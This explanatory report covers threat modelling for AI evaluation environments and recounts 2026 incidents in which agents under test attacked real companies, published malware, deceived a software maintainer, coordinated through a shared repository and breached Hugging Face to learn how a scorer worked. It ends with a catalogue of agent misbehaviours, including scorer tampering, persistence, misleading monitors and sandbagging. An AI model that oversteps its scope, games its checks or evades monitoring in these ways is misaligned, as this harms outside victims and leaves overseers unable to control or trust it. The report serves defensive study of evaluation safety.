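# Threat modelling and monitoring for AI evaluation and red-teaming environments

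## What is being protected when an AI system is tested, and from whom?

An AI evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, under conditions the tester chooses. Developers evaluate their own models, and independent teams run evaluations too. Many of the systems tested are now agents, which are AI models that can use software tools to take a long series of actions towards a goal instead of answering a single question. To give an agent somewhere to act, testers build an evaluation environment, which includes every machine, program, network connection, password and record that the test runs on. They often switch off some of the agent's safeguards in this environment to see the behaviour those safeguards normally suppress. Threat modelling means working out beforehand what could go wrong in the environment and who would be harmed, and monitoring means noticing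 when something does go wrong.

### One run, start to finish

To test whether an agent can find a hidden file on an office network, an evaluator might simulate the network with a few virtual computers, one of which holds a text file containing a secret string. A simulated network for testing attack or defence skills is called a cyber range.

The run starts in the harness, the software that gives the model its task and handles its tool calls. The harness sends the model a written instruction, such as to find a file and report a string, and a list of the available tools, such as a terminal and a file reader. The model responds with text that includes a request to run a command. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, an isolated machine or container, and sends back the output. (A container is a lighter kind of isolation: its programs share the host computer's operating system but see only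 their own files and processes.) The model then requests another command, and this cycle can repeat many times in one run.

The agent soon needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program into a system. The evaluator has left some for it, perhaps a junior employee's login to the simulated office. Others are there because the environment needs them to work, and the agent is not meant to use them. Examples are the key the harness uses to reach the model and the one that controls the evaluator's cloud account.

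Traffic leaving the sandbox passes through a network gateway. In the simplest design, the gateway forwards traffic to the virtual office and drops everything else. If the task needs something from outside, such as a software package, the evaluator can give the gateway an egress allowlist, a list of the only outside destinations that traffic may reach. The gateway therefore enforces part of the test's scope, which defines the systems and people the agent may interact with and the kinds of action it may take.

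When the agent reports a string, the scorer (a program here, a second model in other tests) compares it with the right answer and records a pass or a fail. The harness keeps a transcript of the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls and their results. A monitor, which may be a rule, a program, a model or a person, checks the activity for signs that the agent has left its scope.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes an apparatus of this kind as a tuple, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). In the hidden-file run, U is the agent, E is the virtual office, and B is the boundary around them. C is the set of things the experimenter can vary, such as where the file sits. M is the monitors, I is the means of intervening in a run, and A is the records that remain afterwards. R is the residual risk, meaning whatever may still cross the boundary outwards despite the controls. I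 and R are the most useful elements, because anyone who fills in the tuple has to state how the run would be stopped and what could still get out. The paper calls the whole apparatus a sandbox, but in the older, narrower sense from computer security, a sandbox is only the restricted place where untrusted programs run.

### Threat modelling in four questions

Threat modelling comes from computer security and predates AI agents. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *threat modeling*, defines it as a kind of risk assessment that looks at both the attacking and the defending side of a system. *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto written by fifteen practitioners, reduces it to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about that, and whether the team did a good enough job.

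For the hidden-file run, we start by drawing the parts above, with arrows for the data and commands that pass between them. We then add two kinds of mark, the first of which is for assets. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines an asset as a thing of value in the system that needs protection, with examples ranging from cryptographic keys to customer trust. Here the assets include the scorer's copy of the answer, the credentials, the computers that host the simulation, and the model's weights if the environment holds them (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has copied the model). The test result is also an asset, because an evaluator who gets a score nobody can believe has spent money and learned nothing. Other people's computers, on the far side of the gateway, are assets too.

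The other mark shows trust boundaries, which are lines where data or commands pass between parts that the designers trust to different degrees. One runs between the sandbox and the harness, and another between the gateway and the public internet. Microsoft advises designers to authenticate and authorise calls that cross a trust boundary, and to treat data that crosses one as suspect until it has been checked.

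What can go wrong depends on the adversary, the person or thing whose actions the defences must withstand. Under the UK Government's *Performing threat modelling*, teams gather information on an adversary's motivation, intent and capability before they begin modelling. Microsoft wants each written threat to include the actor, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. A conventional entry for the hidden-file run might describe an outsider (actor) who finds the harness's model key in a public code repository (precondition) and uses it to query an unreleased model (action), so that the developer loses control over who has access to the model (consequence). Checklists of attack types help beginners, but Microsoft warns that they do not replace thinking like a capable and motivated attacker, which includes challenging the assumptions in one's own design. One of its examples is the assumption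 that every authenticated user has benign intent. An agent under test is, in effect, an authenticated user, because the evaluator gave it the login.

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) lists four answers to the third question: a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. An evaluator who removes the internet connection from the hidden-file run eliminates one route to outside harm, whereas an allowlist only mitigates the risk. The evaluator can reasonably accept the risk that the agent wrecks the virtual office, since they can rebuild it from a saved copy.

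Shostack, who developed the questions between 2006 and 2014, words the last one slightly differently, as "Did we do a good job?" He accepts that "good enough" suits organisations new to the practice, but thinks it draws attention away from long-term results, such as whether later incident reports become fewer or less severe. Long-term results seem the better focus for an evaluation environment, because the system being tested changes with every new model.

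### Attacking the model and attacking the room

Evaluators can answer the fourth question by attacking their own defences. This is called red-teaming, but in AI the word most often means attacking a model to find its faults. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), Tlaie and Farrell (2025) use it in this second sense, for testers probing a model's guardrails with inputs such as requests for content it ought to refuse.

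Red-teaming can also mean attacking the test environment itself. A team tries to get out of the sandbox, past the gateway or around the monitor, and its findings about the environment apply to any model the evaluator puts there next. The team doesn't need an AI model to do this. A test in which an agent attacks a cyber range may also be called red-teaming, but it measures the agent's skill at attacking. If the agent stays inside the range, that is little evidence that it couldn't have left, because it may never have tried.

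### What evaluators used to guard against

Until recently, the adversary in a threat model for AI evaluations was human. Tlaie and Farrell wrote theirs in March 2025 for remote evaluations, in which outside testers examine a company's model with access to some of its internal workings. They graded twelve scenarios on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources (from hobbyists to state-sponsored campaigns) and one for how far the threat depends on intent. The scenarios include a foreign government stealing the model's weights, an evaluator giving up a login in response to a phishing message, and a contractor with a grudge leaking confidential material. At the accidental end of the second scale, someone posts a key in public, or a badly configured environment shared between projects exposes evaluation data, including test questions, to people who should not see it.

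None of the twelve has the model as the source of the harm, and the paper treats the model as an asset to protect. It does recommend a sandbox for adversarial testing, but as protection against malicious testers who might get the model to reveal proprietary details. The list was reasonable for a paper about how companies can let outsiders examine a valuable secret.

A second line of work, from the same month, did address the risk from a model's output. The usual way to test code written by a language model is to run it. In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) pointed out that evaluators were therefore running untrusted programs on their own machines, and reported anecdotally that these were sometimes personal laptops with few or no protections. They named several ways the code could become harmful: a malicious developer trains the model to insert harmful code, a malicious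 user manipulates the prompt, or poor training data teaches the model insecure habits without anyone intending it.

SandboxEval was an early and modest example of attacking the environment instead of the model. It is a set of 51 short, handwritten Python programs, each of which attempts one thing that hostile code might do. Nineteen look for information about the system, its directories and its files. Seventeen try to change files or their permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside world, and seven attempt something destructive, such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down. The evaluator runs them in the scoring step, where the model's code would run, and records which ones the environment stops.

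Rabin and colleagues ran the suite on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff confines untrusted code to a container and blocks all network traffic except to a few internal addresses that the platform needs. Every attempt at outside communication failed on Dyff. On a research laptop, all of these attempts succeeded, as did attempts to force a restart or shutdown. However, code in the Dyff container could read environment variables (settings that the system passes to every program it starts), and some of these contained keys and internal addresses. This is the same credential problem found in the hidden-file run. Its presence on a platform whose maintainers had thought about security is a fair argument for testing a configuration instead of trusting it.

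The suite has limits, most of which the researchers state. For the riskier actions, they checked for a permission instead of doing the damage, so "denied" is partly an inference. The tests cover only Linux, and the 51 actions are a sample of what hostile code could do. One part of the paper is also dated. The researchers asked three small code-writing models to produce the tests, but on average only 16.47% of the output was valid code, or 40.13% after they removed the surrounding explanatory text, so they went back to writing the tests by hand.

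### Why a test is not a small deployment

An evaluation may need different protections from a public release, even though it can look like a smaller, safer version of one. Lu (2026) argues in *Safe AI Evaluation*, a November article from the Australian research agency CSIRO, that the two differ on five points.

| | During evaluation | During deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability uncertainty | Testers look for abilities and failures that the controls may never have met | Controls fit abilities that somebody has already assessed; changes call for a new assessment |
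| Control configuration | Testers may relax chosen controls to see what they would suppress | Controls stay on |
| Control placement | Protective controls sit outside the boundary under test | Controls operate throughout the system |
| Observation | High-risk runs may justify fuller records, closer review and a lower threshold for flagging | Monitoring has to work at scale without swamping reviewers with false alarms |
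| Intervention | A foreseen failure may continue inside safe containment; testers stop the run if containment is under threat or it reaches agreed limits | Operators block or contain unsafe activity, then escalate, suspend or shut down |

The rows on configuration and placement belong together. If the evaluator of the hidden-file run switches off the training or filters that make the model refuse to attack computers, protecting outsiders depends entirely on controls that the agent cannot reach or alter, such as the gateway. Evaluation differs most from ordinary security practice in how it handles intervention. A corporate security team would cut the agent off when it breaks from one virtual computer into the next, while the evaluator may well let it continue because the run is meant to study that behaviour. The evaluator does have to stop the run if traffic heads for a real address.

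Lu's other argument concerns what happens within a single run. In conventional software testing, a program that fails a test case stays failed until a programmer changes it and reruns the test. An agent that fails can make a new plan, switch tools, look for information elsewhere, hand part of the work to another agent, or write a tool it lacks. Because the agent can keep trying and the harness usually specifies only the outcome, the test becomes a search for any route to the goal, including routes the evaluator never thought of. If a set-up error has left the hidden file off the network, for example, no legitimate route exists, but the agent is still instructed to find the string. It may then look for the answer in any other system it can reach, including the scorer and the open internet.

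Deployed agents also plan and retry, so the search alone does not distinguish evaluation from deployment. Evaluation adds the other conditions in the table, namely relaxed safeguards and abilities that nobody has yet measured. Lu argues that a control does not have to be as clever as the agent, since a network rule can block the public internet whatever the agent is planning, though she grants that not every safety condition is so easy to check.

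Each of SandboxEval's programs tried one action and reported the outcome. An agent in a retry loop can try a second action because the first one failed, and combine what it learned from both. This also means the evaluator has to protect more people. The older threat models mainly covered the developer's secrets and the evaluator's machines. Lu's possible victims include organisations that "neither train, evaluate nor host the model", and agents under test had already reached some of them by the time she wrote.

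## What happened when agents under test reached real systems in 2026?

The incidents of 2026 began in cybersecurity tests, where the agent's task was to break into something. The agents gained access to outside systems in three different ways. The UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access on purpose, and they used it for things the test did not cover. In tests built by the contractor Irregular, people left a connection open by mistake. At OpenAI, agents broke through a boundary meant to contain them. An evaluator who fixes one of these faults is still exposed to the other two.

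### Permitted access used out of scope: the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, was comparing a new cyber range with one it already used. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff tested seven models across the two ranges, in 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity in the public versions of these models.

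Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. But AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, so nothing technical stopped them from going beyond the test's scope and attacking a website. No one had told the agents to leave outside systems alone either. AISI had not thought such an instruction clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.

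Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs. The worst sequence came from one Mythos 5 agent. Willison (2026), a programmer who reproduced parts of AISI's longer technical report on his blog, shows that the agent searched the internet for words connected with the exercise, found a public software project and apparently mistook it for part of the task. It then tried to get malicious code into the project by inventing identities, using one to vouch for another, and writing to the project's maintainers. It also planted text intended to mislead other people's AI coding tools. When an outsider warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and, as SC Media reports, used a second account to try to discredit him. The timeline that Willison reproduces covers 34.5 hours. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that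 AISI considered this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that had not been specifically told to deceive.

One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with accounts and material they could reuse. Later agents found and used these, which affects how we should interpret the numbers.

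On the morning of 28 July, the general monitoring used by AISI's security team flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The evaluation staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had started three days earlier, and AISI had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation itself.

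AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. A human maintainer refused the malicious code. However, the test did have some outside effects. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in their own isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone's vigilance.

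AISI says the agents went out of scope because they were persistent and the task was hard, and a mistake in the prompt sometimes made it harder. In a number of runs, the faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the scope. The faulty prompt cannot be the whole cause, because agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and it also blames itself for not reassessing that risk soon enough as models improved.

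#### How often did it happen?

Runs are a better unit than actions here, since one agent can take a dozen actions in a single run. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs (about 3%). These rates would be loose estimates even if every run were independent. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated by Wilson's method, are about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and about 0.5% to 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

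The estimates are weaker still because the runs were not independent. AISI traces the cases mainly to one sustained line of activity by one agent, and later agents picked up what an earlier one had left. A run that goes wrong because it found another run's leftovers is not independent evidence about the model. If, purely for illustration, five of the nine Mythos 5 runs had followed such a trail, only four, or about 9%, would have gone out of scope on their own. The faulty prompts are a further problem because they affected only some runs.

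The remaining five models had 44 runs between them and took none of the 19 actions. This is less reassuring than it looks because, if the runs were split evenly, each model would have had only about nine. A model with Mythos 5's measured rate would have about a one in eight chance of taking no such action in nine independent runs.

### A connection left open by mistake: the Irregular tests

Irregular builds and helps run security tests for several of the large AI developers. Its part in the 2026 incidents came to light because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had broken into another company. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it found six runs, out of 141,006, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Four of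 the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents. In August it found a fourth incident, dating from January, which it described in a later alignment assessment.

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular. As in the hidden-file run, the agent has to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Anthropic intended these environments to be sealed and told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with its partner. The prompt also didn't list which systems were in or out of scope, so containment depended entirely on the network being closed.

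The four incidents went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's later account adds that it deleted records. In all four runs the model's written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the company was real, and it carried on.
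- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further in.
- An internal research model could not reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real and stopped.
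- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the January case, broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Nobody noticed the intrusions at the time, including the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach. Incidents in the first batch, the earliest of which dated from April, went unnoticed for up to three months, and the January case for about seven. According to Anthropic, its first search missed the January case because the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of comparable severity. The runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a fairly slow reviewer could have caught some of them in progress.

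Anthropic's six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is not comparable to AISI's 10 in 122, because all of AISI's agents had internet access. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model might conceivably have obtained access, and the company says most of its cyber evaluations have no internet connection. The rate among runs that were actually online must be higher, but it can't be calculated from these numbers.

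In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the set-up. Nobody had checked all the routes to the internet before the tests began, nobody was monitoring the logs in real time, and neither company had reviewed the transcripts thoroughly enough. Irregular broadly agreed, and its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in some of its environments. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular normally checks that an invented target does not share a real company's name, but made a mistake this time. Irregular's instructions gave the agent internal addresses for the simulated target but did not restrict it to them.

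OpenAI and Meta used the same contractor, Irregular. In a post about outside tests of its models, OpenAI describes an Irregular environment that was supposed to be isolated but wasn't. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the name of a fictional target again matched a real domain, and the model exploited the real website. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that a Meta model also got online and compromised an outside organisation while Irregular was testing it. Less information is public about the Meta case. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) classes it as a configuration failure because Meta confirmed that its evaluator had made a mistake, but adds a caveat about the sourcing.

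The number of incidents is disputed. Irregular has given no total, and The Record quotes it as arguing that the cases are "not materially separate incidents" because they came from a single evaluation scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Although one faulty network setting may well have caused all of them, the number of victims matters more to an organisation whose database was copied, and a contractor that counts only root causes will make its record look better than it was. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that he saw a lot of "marketing spin" in Irregular's post.

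### A boundary the agents broke: OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's case is the largest, and the only one in which agents defeated technical controls to get out of the test environment. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and must produce a working attack that uses it. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model, never intended for release, that it had trained for persistence and for collaboration among agents. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that would normally block such work, according to its August 2026 technical report.

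Each agent had its own container with no direct connection to the internet. Since many tasks need software packages, OpenAI ran an internal package repository that fetched them from the internet for the agents. This arrangement is common and sensible, but it lets agents reach a machine that can reach the internet. OpenAI also intended the agents to be isolated from one another, but they shared one credential for the repository, which was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

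#### The warnings

The problem began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried and failed to make the repository fetch them. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the repository asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found and answered such notes, which turned the repository into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a vulnerability in the repository to get online. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some instances of forbidden internet access.

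On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and it continued until the repository failed under the load late on 4 July. Responders discovered only then that agents had taken over the repository. They took it offline, fixed the faults they had found, and let cyber evaluations resume on 7 July. The Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair, since OpenAI itself says that some of the missed signals could have prompted an earlier response.

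#### The attack

The new runs included agents from the research model, which had been in training while the earlier message board existed. On 8 July agents found another way to leave each other messages through the repository and another route to the internet. Within days they turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, including material related to their tests.

OpenAI brought in METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study what the agents did. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved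 ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most around 6% of the total, but over 90% of the agents already on the board when the attack began joined in.

In METR's reconstruction, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how ExploitGym would score them. They had already worked out, within hours, how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they inferred from ExploitGym's published description that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. To get round this check, they searched Hugging Face for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

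#### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face found the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably dealing with the same incident. That was twelve days after agents in these runs first got online and nine days after they started running code on Hugging Face's servers.

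The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from one machine to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also used a customer's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into a customer's program running on the cloud provider Modal. Inside OpenAI, agents from a different unreleased model found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

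#### What OpenAI and METR say caused it

OpenAI describes an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew more and more of them in. The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is good. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR cites a higher estimate from ExploitGym's creators, that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. The 22% and 30–40% figures measure different things, since a model can pass an impossible task by cheating.

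Training also contributed. OpenAI found that the research model had been rewarded for probing its surroundings when expected tools were missing, and that it probed more often as one of its training runs progressed. On security, OpenAI points to previously unknown vulnerabilities in the repository software and indirect routes out of the network. It puts somewhat less emphasis on its decision to resume testing two days after finding that agents had taken over the repository, though that decision looks at least as important in hindsight.

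#### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July onwards. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, response or planned fixes, and could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though METR states that no important redaction went unexplained.

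METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, in what seemed to be small tests. There was far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they delegated most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found its work unreliable, because it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. METR thinks the model may have misled them, although they caught no instance of it. These problems cast little doubt on the basic sequence of events, which OpenAI's separate account supports. The agents' motive is less certain, because the evidence for it is their written reasoning, which was largely selected and summarised by another AI.

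### Were these human failures?

Many people attributed these cases to ordinary mistakes by testers. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. Willison found the AISI case "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had run the agents without network sandboxing and had switched off the developers' classifiers.

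There is considerable support for this view. Anthropic still believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The agents had also been told to attack something, so when AISI or its critics call the behaviour unprompted, they can only mean the choice of victims and methods. In all three main cases, some of the agents had no legitimate way to finish their task, or wrongly believed they had none. AISI's faulty prompts made a solvable task look impossible, some ExploitGym tasks really were impossible, and two of Anthropic's models had trouble reaching their simulated targets. If Lu is right about agents that keep trying until they find any route to the goal, trouble would be expected in these conditions. OpenAI's later experiments also support this view. In preliminary tests, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure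 during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for its public products.

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had gone back to points in the transcripts, edited the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue from there. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown the same computer output without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise it as coming from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the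 evidence in whatever way let it continue. It names recklessness as a second fault.

Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, which suggests that a clear statement of scope might have helped. In July, the research model looked like a good example because it had stopped on its own. But it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays of its run, so it may have stopped by chance.

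Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in it about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Still, the rates suggest that models respond differently to the same badly built test.

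The OpenAI case is the hardest to blame on configuration alone. The ExploitGym instructions allowed agents to use only the intended vulnerability. The agents discussed that rule at length and worked hard to get round it. METR found that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined anyway, because they thought it would help the other agents. There were human errors, including the shared credential and the decision not to stop the run in June. But the containers had no direct internet connection, as intended, and the agents found previously unknown vulnerabilities to get round that restriction.

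Both explanations can be true of the same incident. A closed network would have stopped the intrusions from Irregular's tests, and so would a model that gave up when it saw evidence that it had reached a real company. The evaluator controls only the network. It cannot rely on restraint from a model whose behaviour it is still measuring, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it shouldn't rely on a single network restriction either.

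The table compares the three main cases. The Irregular column covers only the tests of Anthropic's models, for which the public record is fullest.

| | AISI | Irregular's tests of Claude models | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Permitted access used out of scope | Boundary misconfigured by people | Boundary broken by the agents |
| Set-up | 122 runs on two cyber ranges, seven models, developers' cyber classifiers off | Capture-the-flag exercises, production safeguards off | ExploitGym, 898 tasks, tens of thousands of agents, cyber classifiers off |
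| Intended boundary | Internet open for downloading tools; attacks confined to the range, but with no explicit instruction | No internet access | No direct internet access; agents isolated from one another |
| What the agents did | 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 runs, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public project | Gained access to real systems in seven runs across four incidents | About 1,200 communicated on the main board; about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face |
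| Who noticed | AISI's security team, through general monitoring | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Hugging Face first; OpenAI later, through an alert about other activity |
| Delay | Three days from the start of the activity to the alert | Up to three months for the first three incidents, about seven for the fourth | Twelve days from internet access in the July runs to recognition; first warnings in May |
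| Harm | None evidenced; brief access to an outsider's isolated environment | Stolen credentials, data accessed and records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems | Production servers compromised, private code and data taken, other parties' accounts and systems used |
| Causes named by investigators | Persistence, hard and sometimes faulty tasks, open internet, no purpose-built monitoring, missing instructions | Misconfigured network, a real company's name, too little checking; later also biased reasoning and recklessness | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, behaviour reinforced in training, unknown software vulnerabilities |

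## How does a threat model change when the agent itself may misbehave?

If the agent under test may misbehave, the evaluator has to add it to the list of adversaries and recheck every other entry, because many of them assume that the agent follows its instructions. NIST raised this possibility before the summer's incidents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a NIST request for comments covered uncompromised models that still do damage through misaligned objectives or specification gaming (meeting the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose). Most of the organisations that replied, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to extend existing security frameworks instead of building a new one. That seems right for threat modelling, since evaluators can still use the same four questions, even though the answers change.

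The agent most resembles an insider, an employee or contractor who already has a login and can do harm without breaking in. Security teams handle insiders by giving each person only the access the job needs and by keeping records out of their reach, and both measures suit agents too. But a company can reasonably assume that few of its staff will turn on it and that those who do will mostly act alone. Copies of one model share the same training, so whatever causes one copy to go out of scope may cause hundreds to do so at once, as OpenAI found in July. An agent also doesn't risk losing a job or its freedom, as an insider does.

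Singh and colleagues put a misaligned or malicious system under test first in their list of ten threat classes. The list also includes outside attackers, human insiders, poisoned software and people who game benchmarks, and an evaluator should keep them in the threat model.

### Two official guides

NIST wrote the US guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It was published on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's term for AI. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The guide followed a NIST workshop in May and grew out of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which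 the White House asked NIST to bring AI into established incident-response practice.

The agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and CISA singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, as The Vanguard USA reports. Compliance is voluntary. The ten practices fall into five stages: two each for preparing, detecting and responding, one for recovering, and three for reporting.

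The guide's main contribution to threat modelling is its definition of a control incident, in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits the operator has set on the task or on human oversight. A near miss falls short of this but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of it, such as when an agent finds a working route out of the sandbox and doesn't use it. National Law Review notes that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. The two overlap when an agent breaks into somebody else's system, but the guide also gives examples that involve no hacking, such as moving physical equipment without authority or making unauthorised payments.

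The Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November 2026. *Securing AI testing environments* is mainly for senior leaders who authorise tests of AI cyber capability. It covers higher-risk testing, where agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards, but not systems in everyday use. The first key action it lists is threat modelling, to identify how an agent could misuse tools, permissions or network access. The Directorate also warns leaders not to rely solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It uses "harness" more broadly than most evaluators do, to mean something close to the whole evaluation environment, including controls, monitoring and supporting infrastructure.

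In May 2026, before the US document appeared, six agencies from five countries, including the NSA and CISA, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian testing guide complements. National Law Review is therefore too generous in describing the US document as the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of AI agents. The US document does go further than a general adoption guide, because it names harm that starts with the agent and gives evaluators a procedure for it.

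### Eight ways an agent can misbehave

An evaluator can use the catalogue below as a checklist. Some of the examples come from the 2026 incidents and others are hypothetical.

- Acting out of scope: an agent with instructions to attack a fictional company attacks a real one with the same name.
- Gaming or tampering with the scorer: an agent copies the secret string from the scorer and submits it without doing the task.
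- Making contact between runs that should be separate: an agent leaves a note in shared storage, and an agent in another run acts on it.
- Persisting after a run: an agent plants a program that restarts, or reopens access, after the evaluator has ended the run.
- Deceiving people: one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the police in Philadelphia in July 2026.
- Making unmonitored copies of the weights, or running unmonitored inference (getting output from a model): an agent uses a stray key to query the model outside the harness, where nothing keeps a transcript.
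- Misleading the AI systems that assist the test: an agent's output includes text meant to make the monitoring model report that all is well.
- Hiding ability: an agent fails on purpose a task it could complete, and the evaluator rates the model as less dangerous than it is.

The police tip went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga.

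#### How often do they happen?

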